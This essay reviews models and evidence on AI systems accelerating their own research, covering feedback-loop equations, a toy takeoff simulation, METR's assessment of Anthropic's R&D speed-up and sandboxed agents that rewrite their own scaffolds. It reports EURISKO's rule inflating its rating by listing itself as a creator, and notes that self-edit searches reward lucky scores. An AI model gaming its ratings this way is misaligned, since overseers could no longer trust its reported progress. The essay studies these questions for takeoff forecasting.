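To see what rounds do, take the p = 1.2 process again and let it move in half-year steps. In each step, A gains half a year's worth of improvement at the speed it had when the step began. The effect on all three processes after four years is as follows, again only as an illustration:

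| Growth exponent p | Continuous improvement | Half-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 14 |
| 1 | 55 | 26 |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | 72 |

Waiting for each round to finish slows the fastest process most, because it depends most on feeding its gains back in. At the end of year five, the continuous version reaches infinity, while the version with rounds is at about 370.

Ord shows that a process like this can never have a singularity, however much each round adds. If no round takes less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Adding 1 to A in every round would then be enough, and so would shrinking gains whose total has no limit.

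Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

Rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, but they could get much shorter. Suppose the first round takes half a year, each later round takes 10 percent less time than the last, and each raises the AI's capability, A, by 10 percent. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. If a round must take at least a week, rounds reach that minimum after about 4.8 years, and growth becomes exponential. At 52 rounds a year, A then multiplies by about 140 every year, compared with about 1.2 at the beginning.

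Ord finds it plausible that progress will go roughly as follows. It is exponential at human speed, then accelerates while AI takes over the work and shortens each round of improvement, then is exponential again at machine speed. Eventually it levels off as the AI approaches some limit of its hardware, training data or basic design.

Any minimum time per loop would depend on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, through months for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a base model), to seconds for a scaffold. The shortest loops, however, improve only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside it stays the same.

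The argument about infinity matters less than it may appear, because hardly anyone expected what it rules out. It is useful for showing that researchers should measure generation time. Ord suggests that requiring the leading AI companies to report it may be good policy.

Ord also warns against reading too much into growth rates. If an AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach a singularity, though many people would expect one from those figures. No record of a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on how the AI will behave at levels it hasn't reached. A process can also be dangerous without a singularity. AI that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

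### More labour or more intelligence?

The step from human to AI researchers used A as a measure of efficiency, so as A rises, the same computers run more AI researchers, but each is no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls what these models describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. His example is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which also includes a second loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. Ord regards efficiency models as something of a lower limit, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more worthwhile.

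Chan and colleagues try to extend the same equation to research that makes each AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. The equation still holds if a gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example that shows why. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people who have worked in research would believe this.

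Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. In the model, research needs all of the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

Progress can't keep accelerating if only efficiency or only capability improves. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks ever faster, but the humans who do the rest limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

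In symbols, suppose that a 1 percent rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. There are then two versions of r:

- for efficiency, λη/β
- for capability, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The number σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well one task can stand in for another. In the long run, the smaller of the two versions of r determines whether progress accelerates, so both have to exceed 1. A capability r of 3 can't make up for an efficiency r of 0.9. If η is 1, the first version equals λ/β, so the standard model in effect covers only half of the condition.

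In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite takes over all of the research, but acceleration can still sustain itself if the human share shrinks fast enough. The derivation above assumed full automation from the start. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats doing it better as equivalent to doing more of it, which is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

Whether an AI's progress is faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one person measures an AI by A, which follows dA/dt = A log A, and another measures it by B = log A. Then dB/dt = B, so the first person sees faster-than-exponential growth and the second sees ordinary exponential growth, and neither is mistaken. They would agree about whether there is a singularity, because A can't reach infinity in finite time unless its logarithm does too.

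Other measures could reach infinity without much happening. Ord's example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test would have an infinite horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

### A toy program that searches for better algorithms

None of these equations describes how an AI finds an improvement. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulates this search in a short program. The model assumes that a more intelligent AI can search more widely for a better version of itself. An AI that can find no better version nearby might therefore eventually search far enough to find a much better one and jump to it.

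In the program, each point of a landscape stands for an algorithm, and the height of the point is that algorithm's intelligence. The landscapes are grids with between one and eight dimensions. To fill them with heights, niplav adapted the diamond-square algorithm, a method that programmers devised for drawing realistic mountains. The AI starts at a random point and then goes through 2,048 rounds, each with three steps:

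1. Its resources grow by 0.1 percent, as if it had earned some money and bought hardware. Its intelligence in practice is the height of its point multiplied by its resources.
2. It moves to the highest adjacent point, if that is higher than its own.
3. It examines every point in a box around it and moves to the highest one. The more intelligent it is, the bigger the box.

In niplav's code, the number of points in the box grows roughly with the square of intelligence, though the accompanying text gives the relation as cubic. niplav calls this choice "pretty much arbitrary".

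niplav made 14 landscapes and ran the program once on each. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at some point after the first round. Four of these runs had one jump, four had two, and one had three. In one four-dimensional landscape, the second jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. niplav suggests that jumps come later and are bigger in larger landscapes.

Because niplav published the code, we can trace these results to the choices that produced them. The five runs without later jumps were on the five smallest landscapes, which had fewer than 275,000 points each, while the other nine had more than a million. The squared search explains much of this. On a one-dimensional landscape, an AI with an intelligence of 256 examines 65,536 points in each direction. That covers essentially all of the four smallest landscapes, so the AI soon finds the highest point and can't jump again.

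If the box grew in proportion to intelligence instead, the same AI would examine only 256 points in each direction. Even in the smallest landscape, with 8,193 points, it could then miss higher peaks for a long time. How large a landscape must be for late jumps therefore depends on the choice that niplav called arbitrary.

In the fifth small landscape, the AI's intelligence rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in successive rounds. The AI then stopped improving, apart from the growth of its resources. niplav counts this as a run without jumps because the rise came right at the start, but someone else might call it the most explosive takeoff of all the runs.

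The late jumps also depend on the 0.1 percent growth in resources. Once the AI reaches the highest point in its box, its algorithm stops improving, so only additional resources can enlarge the box. Without them, the AI would keep examining the same points and never move again, and all its improvement would have to come in one unbroken series at the beginning. The program therefore doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, because each late jump is set off by hardware bought from outside. The landscape determines how high each jump goes.

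Some of the suddenness may come from the grid. The eight-dimensional landscape is only nine points wide, and the box can extend only a whole number of points in each direction. When the AI's intelligence passes about 39, the box's reach grows from two points to three, and it can contain more than ten times as many points. In a landscape without a grid, the search would widen smoothly.

Even the speed of the takeoff depends on what we choose the growth in resources to represent. If it represents Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, niplav calculates that a round lasts about 0.8 days. If it represents the world economy, with a doubling every 20 years, a round lasts about 10.5 days. The same run would take a little over four years in the first case and nearly sixty in the second. The length of a round also stays the same however intelligent the AI becomes, so the program doesn't model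 the shrinking rounds that matter so much in Ord's analysis.

niplav has further reasons for distrusting the results. The real space of algorithms is probably more like an endlessly branching tree than a grid. Most algorithms would have no intelligence at all and a very few would have a great deal, whereas the mountain-drawing method gives neighbouring points similar heights and hardly ever produces a zero. The AI keeps searching the same ground, when a sensible one would remember where it had looked. And there was only one run per landscape, because niplav was using a laptop and had to leave it working overnight. The page gives niplav's confidence in the model as "highly unlikely", and its conclusion calls the findings "very haphazard".

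In a more realistic landscape, good algorithms might be rarer but far better than the rest. The AI might then wait longer for each jump and jump much further, or it might never find a good algorithm at all. niplav hoped sceptics would change the parts of the code they disagreed with and look for conditions under which the jumps disappear.

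## Models filled with measured numbers

niplav had to make up the numbers in that program. To turn a model into a forecast, someone has to measure its inputs, and the people who have tried disagree about whether AI progress would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs in unusual detail, so their model is a good place to find out where the disagreement comes from.

### A loop with three links

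The model follows a single loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute, the more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra research produces better algorithms.

In this model, algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train an AI to a given level. Efficiency rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, measured by the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments.

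Three numbers give the strength of the links:

- r, the returns to research from the previous section, is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- s is how far the ECI rises when efficiency improves by a given proportion.
- u is the proportion by which research effort rises when the AI gains one ECI point.

(The letters s and u are shorthand for this explanation. The paper writes all three links as elasticities.) Progress sustains its own acceleration if

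r × s × u > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. They put s at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. They had almost no evidence for u, so they calculated how large it would have to be. That value is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point.

When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. The last doubling made the AI 4.5 points better. If that improvement doubles the research effort, the next doubling takes as long as the last. If it more than doubles the effort, the next doubling takes less time.

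The paper's rough estimate of u comes from comparing two Claude models. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. (The engineers' answers appeared in the system card, or technical report, for yet another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two halves of the calculation don't quite match.)

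The table shows the forecast these numbers imply if the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months and human staff, chips and training compute then stay fixed.

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | r × s × u | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 0.59 | 10.7 months | 14.2 months | 77 months |
| 15.4 percent | 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 40 months |
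| 20 percent | 1.3 | 6.5 months | 5.3 months | 28 months |

At 9 percent, progress still slows down even though AI helps a great deal. The AI Futures Project uses a similar but larger simulation to forecast takeoff dates. Those dates can't be more reliable than the simulation's inputs, and small changes in the inputs shift the dates by years.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the first 11 points had raised productivity by half and the last five accounted for the rest, each of the last five would have raised it by about 22 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR research note, two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

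### How quickly research pays off

If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are uncertain. The next table gives the threshold for each of four of the efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Required gain per ECI point |
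|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training and use | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | All stages of training and use | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. So the paper's main result, that the loop is still too weak, depends on choosing a low estimate from a list that also contains a much higher one. The choice is defensible, because the high estimate is newer and nobody knows how fast research effort has grown in the meantime.

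Research effort is hard to measure because it combines several inputs, such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. This assumes that a company spending efficiently will move money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either is equally useful. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so the average is near threefold whatever the shares are.

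No company publishes what it spends on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort therefore now grows much faster than threefold a year, while efficiency still triples, r is below 1. For instance, if effort grows tenfold a year, r is 0.48.

The Forethought paper, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reaches a more explosive conclusion from similar data. It collects estimates of how long efficiency takes to double:

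- 15 or 16 months for image recognition
- 4 to 6 months for translation
- 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota
- 8 months for training language models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months
- about 3.6 months for the cost of running language models, which includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins

Eth and Davidson settle on six months for language models, between the last two figures. They find that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers, and conclude that progress could accelerate without more hardware. They call this a "software intelligence explosion".

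The value of r depends heavily on the doubling time. If research effort triples every year, a doubling time of six months gives r = 1.26 and one of eight months gives r = 0.95. The confidence interval for training alone runs from 0.54 to 1.5, so it includes values that imply a fizzle and values that imply an explosion.

The choice of what to count as effort matters as much. If efficiency quadruples in a year in which the number of researchers doubles, r is 2. If effort also includes chips and has tripled, r is 1.26. Counting only researchers attributes to them progress that may have come from experiments run on the extra chips. On the other hand, Eth and Davidson leave out most improvements that let AI do something new, because these are hard to quantify. They think such improvements may have mattered more than efficiency, in which case their data understate software progress.

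The two papers also cover different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson start from an AI that can already do all AI research, so research labour rises in step with efficiency, as in the previous section. In the notation above, s × u is 1, and only r matters. Cunningham and colleagues estimate s × u for today's companies at about 0.59. If r is a little above 1, today's loop could be too weak to cause an explosion, and full automation could still set one off.

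### How much does a better AI add?

The estimate of u rests mainly on what employees say about their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a similar survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR's research has also found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

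Other measurements vary widely. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median worker reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, but METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, since people may spend the time they save on less important work.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless infers from a similar figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the inference.

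We can run the same calculation with the survey's figures. If AI doubled productivity over those 16 points, each point added 4.4 percent, and the loop would have to be about three and a half times as strong to sustain itself. If the gain was only 1.4-fold, each point added 2.1 percent, and the loop would have to be about seven times as strong.

Naam's sceptical essay, published in the same month as the economists' paper, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Believing the workers METR surveyed instead of Anthropic's engineers is enough to move from the first estimate to the second, without any new theory of intelligence.

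Another way to estimate u is to compare the research gains from improving a company's AI with those from running more copies of it, which avoids asking people how productive they feel. Older data on this trade-off suggest that making the AI one point better is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. More copies help research only as much as AI labour matters to it, which Cunningham and colleagues again measure by its share of spending. If running AI researchers takes a fifth of the research budget, one point is worth between 3 and 6 percent more research effort.

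Under this method, the 15 percent threshold is very hard to reach when r is 1. Even if one point is worth 30 percent more copies, AI researchers would have to account for about half of the whole research budget. If a point is worth only 15 percent more copies, they would have to account for slightly more than all of it, which is impossible. But the trade-off comes from two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, one of them from 2023, and AI agents have changed a great deal since then. Current spending figures would therefore be very useful, because a company that spent half of its research budget on AI labour would be much closer to the threshold.

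### When compute or data run short

In Eth and Davidson's software explosion, all the AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. The outcome therefore depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu set out this condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and also tried to measure it.

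Their method uses prices to infer how well compute can replace researchers. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by shifting their spending heavily towards compute, it must be a good replacement for researchers. If they keep buying the two in much the same proportions, they probably need both.

Researchers use chips to run experiments, and the price of an experiment depends on its size as well as the price of chips. Suppose that chips become ten times cheaper while the largest models become ten times bigger. Experiments become ten times cheaper if small ones are still informative, but their price doesn't change if they must be nearly as large as the largest models to be useful. The same purchases therefore lead to different estimates of how well compute replaces labour, depending on which assumption is used. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive,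 citing uncertainty about whether experiments must grow along with models.

They suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, although using AI labour could cut the cost. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, neither replaces the other well.

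Forethought suggests that the limit could loosen because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. This answers the objection if small experiments are enough, but it helps less if each experiment has to grow along with the largest models.

Training compute raises a separate problem. The value of 6.5 for s comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It carries over to better algorithms only if doubling efficiency does as much good as doubling compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones, and they give an extreme example of what this could mean:

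capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute

The "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. A company with that fixed amount of compute could not get past 10,000, however good its AI researchers were.

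Another possible explanation for this history is that companies were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale and little reason to look for others. If the supply of new chips stopped, researchers might find a different kind of improvement. We can't learn from past data whether such improvements exist, because nobody had much need to find them.

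Data could also run short. Beren Millidge, a researcher the economists cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies now filter their pretraining text better, but they can probably make that gain only once. They can keep adding tasks and practice environments for the later stages of training, and AI could help design these. Other researchers have found that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

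Better AI also earns money, which buys chips and data. This adds loops through revenue and investment to the model and makes the condition easier to meet. If the software loop has a strength of 0.59, these other loops need to add only 0.41 to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate them, partly because they expect them to be slower and partly because AI companies' budgets come mostly from investors, who fund them for what they expect AI to do later. A takeoff that depends on new chip factories and power stations would also be easier to see coming.

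### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI helps most with the parts of its own development where improvements are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. It would probably help less with a new basic design, which takes a large training run to test.

Suppose that developing a model involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write overall efficiency A as

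1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI can improve only the second. At the beginning, each process costs 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5. The total can never go below 50, so overall efficiency can't even double.

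The second process accounts for half of the cost at the start, and a 1 percent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by about half a percent. After the tenfold improvement it accounts for 9 percent of the cost, and after the hundredfold improvement for 1 percent. The more the AI improves this process, the less each further improvement raises overall efficiency. This weakens the feedback loop, and the growth spurt stalls because most of the cost now lies elsewhere.

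The stall lasts until AI learns to improve the first process as well. We therefore can't tell from a single spurt in the data whether progress is about to stop or a second spurt will follow. The economists suggest tracking which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI's help. If all the gains are in the second process, a stall is near.

An acceleration could also be real but narrow. Research algorithms might improve faster and faster because AI gets better at optimizing code, while its ability to run a business or treat patients improves much more slowly. The paper separates narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which affects the economy. Only narrow capability has to accelerate for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

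Broad capability also accelerates only if the growth exponent p for efficiency, plus a term for how the link between efficiency and broad capability changes, is greater than 1. Suppose p is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If every 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the link by half a percent, the sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and broad capability doesn't accelerate. AI researchers could then see an explosion that most other people barely noticed. The explosion might not stay narrow, though, because a system optimizing for benchmarks might discover something useful everywhere, such as a method of learning from very few examples.

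### A look inside Anthropic

Most of the missing numbers exist inside AI companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public result of METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic invited METR to do the work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the project, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining data on training, benchmarks, staff and spending. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public.

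Anthropic said its heavy redactions to METR were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap, and that the information was also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

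The best-documented number that survived is a comparison of benchmark scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on that index since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. It might also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which wouldn't make the acceleration at Anthropic less impressive.

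Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't changed lastingly.

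Several people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also puts the result several months ahead of the timeline in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. One company's pace in one year is a useful test of the early part of such a scenario, but it doesn't test the explosive part that comes later.

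METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20 percent without AI. The estimate is a judgment, since no experiment has compared Anthropic's pace with and without Claude. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had put the gain at half as much. METR regarded these quick polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if staff did get 12 times as much done, the company wouldn't necessarily progress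 12 times as fast, because experiments take time and ideas get harder to find. But the gap between 12 and 2 is still a good reason not to put employees' answers straight into a model.

Taken at face value, the same polls could also easily imply a self-sustaining acceleration that METR's data don't establish. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer model, and the two are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, the gain per point exceeds the economists' 15 percent threshold for such acceleration.

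Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

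We can't infer how much faster work goes from the share of it that AI leads. Suppose Claude led 26 percent of the work, measured by the time people used to need for it, and finished that part instantly. If everything else took as long as before and had to happen in sequence, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other 74 percent could easily matter more. METR's interviews support this possibility, since staff said most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon count for more.

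### Faster is not yet self-sustaining

METR's finding that computing power didn't cause the acceleration means only that training compute didn't start growing faster. Compute was still growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of four- to fivefold a year for notable models since 2010. To find out whether progress sustains its own acceleration, we would need to know what would happen if compute, staff and the number of experiments stopped growing.

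A rough calculation shows how much the algorithms would have had to improve. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, and that doubling either one adds the same amount to capability. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and capability improves 1.9 times as fast, efficiency must now grow about 31-fold a year, doubling roughly three times as often as before. These are industry figures, and Anthropic's may differ, but they suggest that a doubling of the overall pace can reflect a larger speedup in software.

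Even so, a large change can be temporary. Suppose a company gets a research assistant that doubles its research effort overnight and never improves again, while r is 1 and the rest of the research effort keeps tripling every year. Efficiency, which had been tripling each year, rises fivefold in the first year with the assistant, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Someone who measured progress after one year would correctly report a large acceleration caused by AI, but should not expect another.

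We would need to compare several generations of AI to tell this company from one in a takeoff, because a single doubled rate is compatible with both. If each new point of capability keeps adding more than the threshold to research effort as the AI improves, the loop can sustain itself. If most of the gain came from the first useful coding agent, the pace will fall back.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) states the same condition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

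Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which applies when two things are true:

1. Overall capabilities progress twice as fast, or Anthropic expects them to, as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.
2. The reason is plausibly that AI is automating AI research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Neither part of Cotra's summary requires the acceleration to be self-sustaining. This is sensible for a safety rule,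 because doubling the rate of progress already halves the time for precautions.

METR looked for signs that the acceleration would soon stop, and found no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident of this result, because it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it got more detailed information. It also measured only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

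The economists' paper ends its review of the data with a list of measurements needed from AI companies. The main ones are the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. According to Mowshowitz's account of the assessment, METR saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, compute in many areas and spending on AI agents over time, as well as internal documents on autonomous research. That is close to what is needed to estimate the strength of Anthropic's loop, but the public version doesn't include enough of it for outsiders to make the estimate.

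## Sandboxed agents that rewrite their own code

Outsiders can't inspect the self-improvement loop inside Anthropic, but they can build and study small ones. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed an early example, EURISKO, around 1980. It was a program whose rules of thumb could create and change other rules of thumb. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981. He won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules.

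Lenat guided the search himself and gave EURISKO only about 40 percent of the credit for the first win. One of its rules earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of more useful rules. Lenat didn't publish the code, and nobody reproduced the results in the decades that followed, so we don't know how much EURISKO's ability to change itself contributed. Today's experiments are easier to repeat, but they raise the same doubts about who makes the improvements and whether a higher score means a better program.

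### How the loop works

Most current experiments start from a coding agent, which can edit the files of its own scaffold. One round usually goes like this:

1. A language model reads the scaffold's code, often with records of tasks that the agent failed, and looks for a weakness. It might find, for example, that the tool for running commands doesn't report when a command fails.
2. It rewrites part of the code. The result is a new agent with the same base model.
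3. An ordinary program runs the new agent on a set of test tasks inside an isolated container. (Whether such isolation would hold a more capable agent is a separate question.)
4. The program keeps the new agent or discards it, usually according to its score.
5. An agent that survives becomes the starting point for another edit. If the loop is fully recursive, this agent also does the editing.

The test tasks are mostly programming problems. SWE-bench, which has several versions, contains real problem reports from software projects. An agent solves one if its changes to the project's code pass the project's tests. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages.

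The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can write such proofs for a real agent, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of earlier agents and can return to any of them, because a change that brings no gain now may still lead to a better agent later.

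*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes a system that tests each new agent on ten tasks to weed out broken ones, then on fifty more to help decide which of the others to build on. It runs the full benchmark only at the end. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, the system raised its Polyglot score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, changes how the search chooses an agent to build on. It uses the scores of an agent's descendants as well as the agent's own. Suppose agent A scores 30 percent and its descendants average 25, while agent B scores 27 percent and its descendants average 33. The Darwin version would tend to build on A and the Huxley version on B. With a small Qwen model from Alibaba, both versions started at 20.0 percent on Polyglot. The Darwin version reached 27.1 percent and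 the Huxley version 30.5.

Testing is the expensive part. According to Fu and colleagues, a full search on SWE-bench can cost more than $22,000. Their system, SIFT, has a second language model read the code of two agents and choose the more promising one, then spends its testing budget on the agents that look best. Ten such comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on fifty Polyglot tasks costs about $6. With the same Qwen model, SIFT reached 31.1 percent for $34.

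### A better programmer or a better test-taker?

Fu and colleagues also tried SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of longer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search. After up to thirty edits, the highest-scoring agent solved 19, as did the highest-scoring agent from a second search without the judging model. They then ran all three agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks. The starting agent solved 26 on average and the other two solved 25 and 26, so neither showed an improvement on the full set.

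Luck could produce an improvement of this size. If thirty equally good agents each had a 28 percent chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the luckiest would solve about 20. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect of luck, but a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will still tend to pick lucky agents. The main new feature of one of the two winners was a check on its own work, but the check was off by default, so it probably never ran.

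The judging model, which had detected this in the code, selected an agent that had solved only 18 of the 50 tasks. That agent averaged 32.7 of the 89 when retested, a real gain over the starting agent. This result comes from only one search of each kind, but it shows that rising best scores aren't enough evidence that a loop is improving anything.

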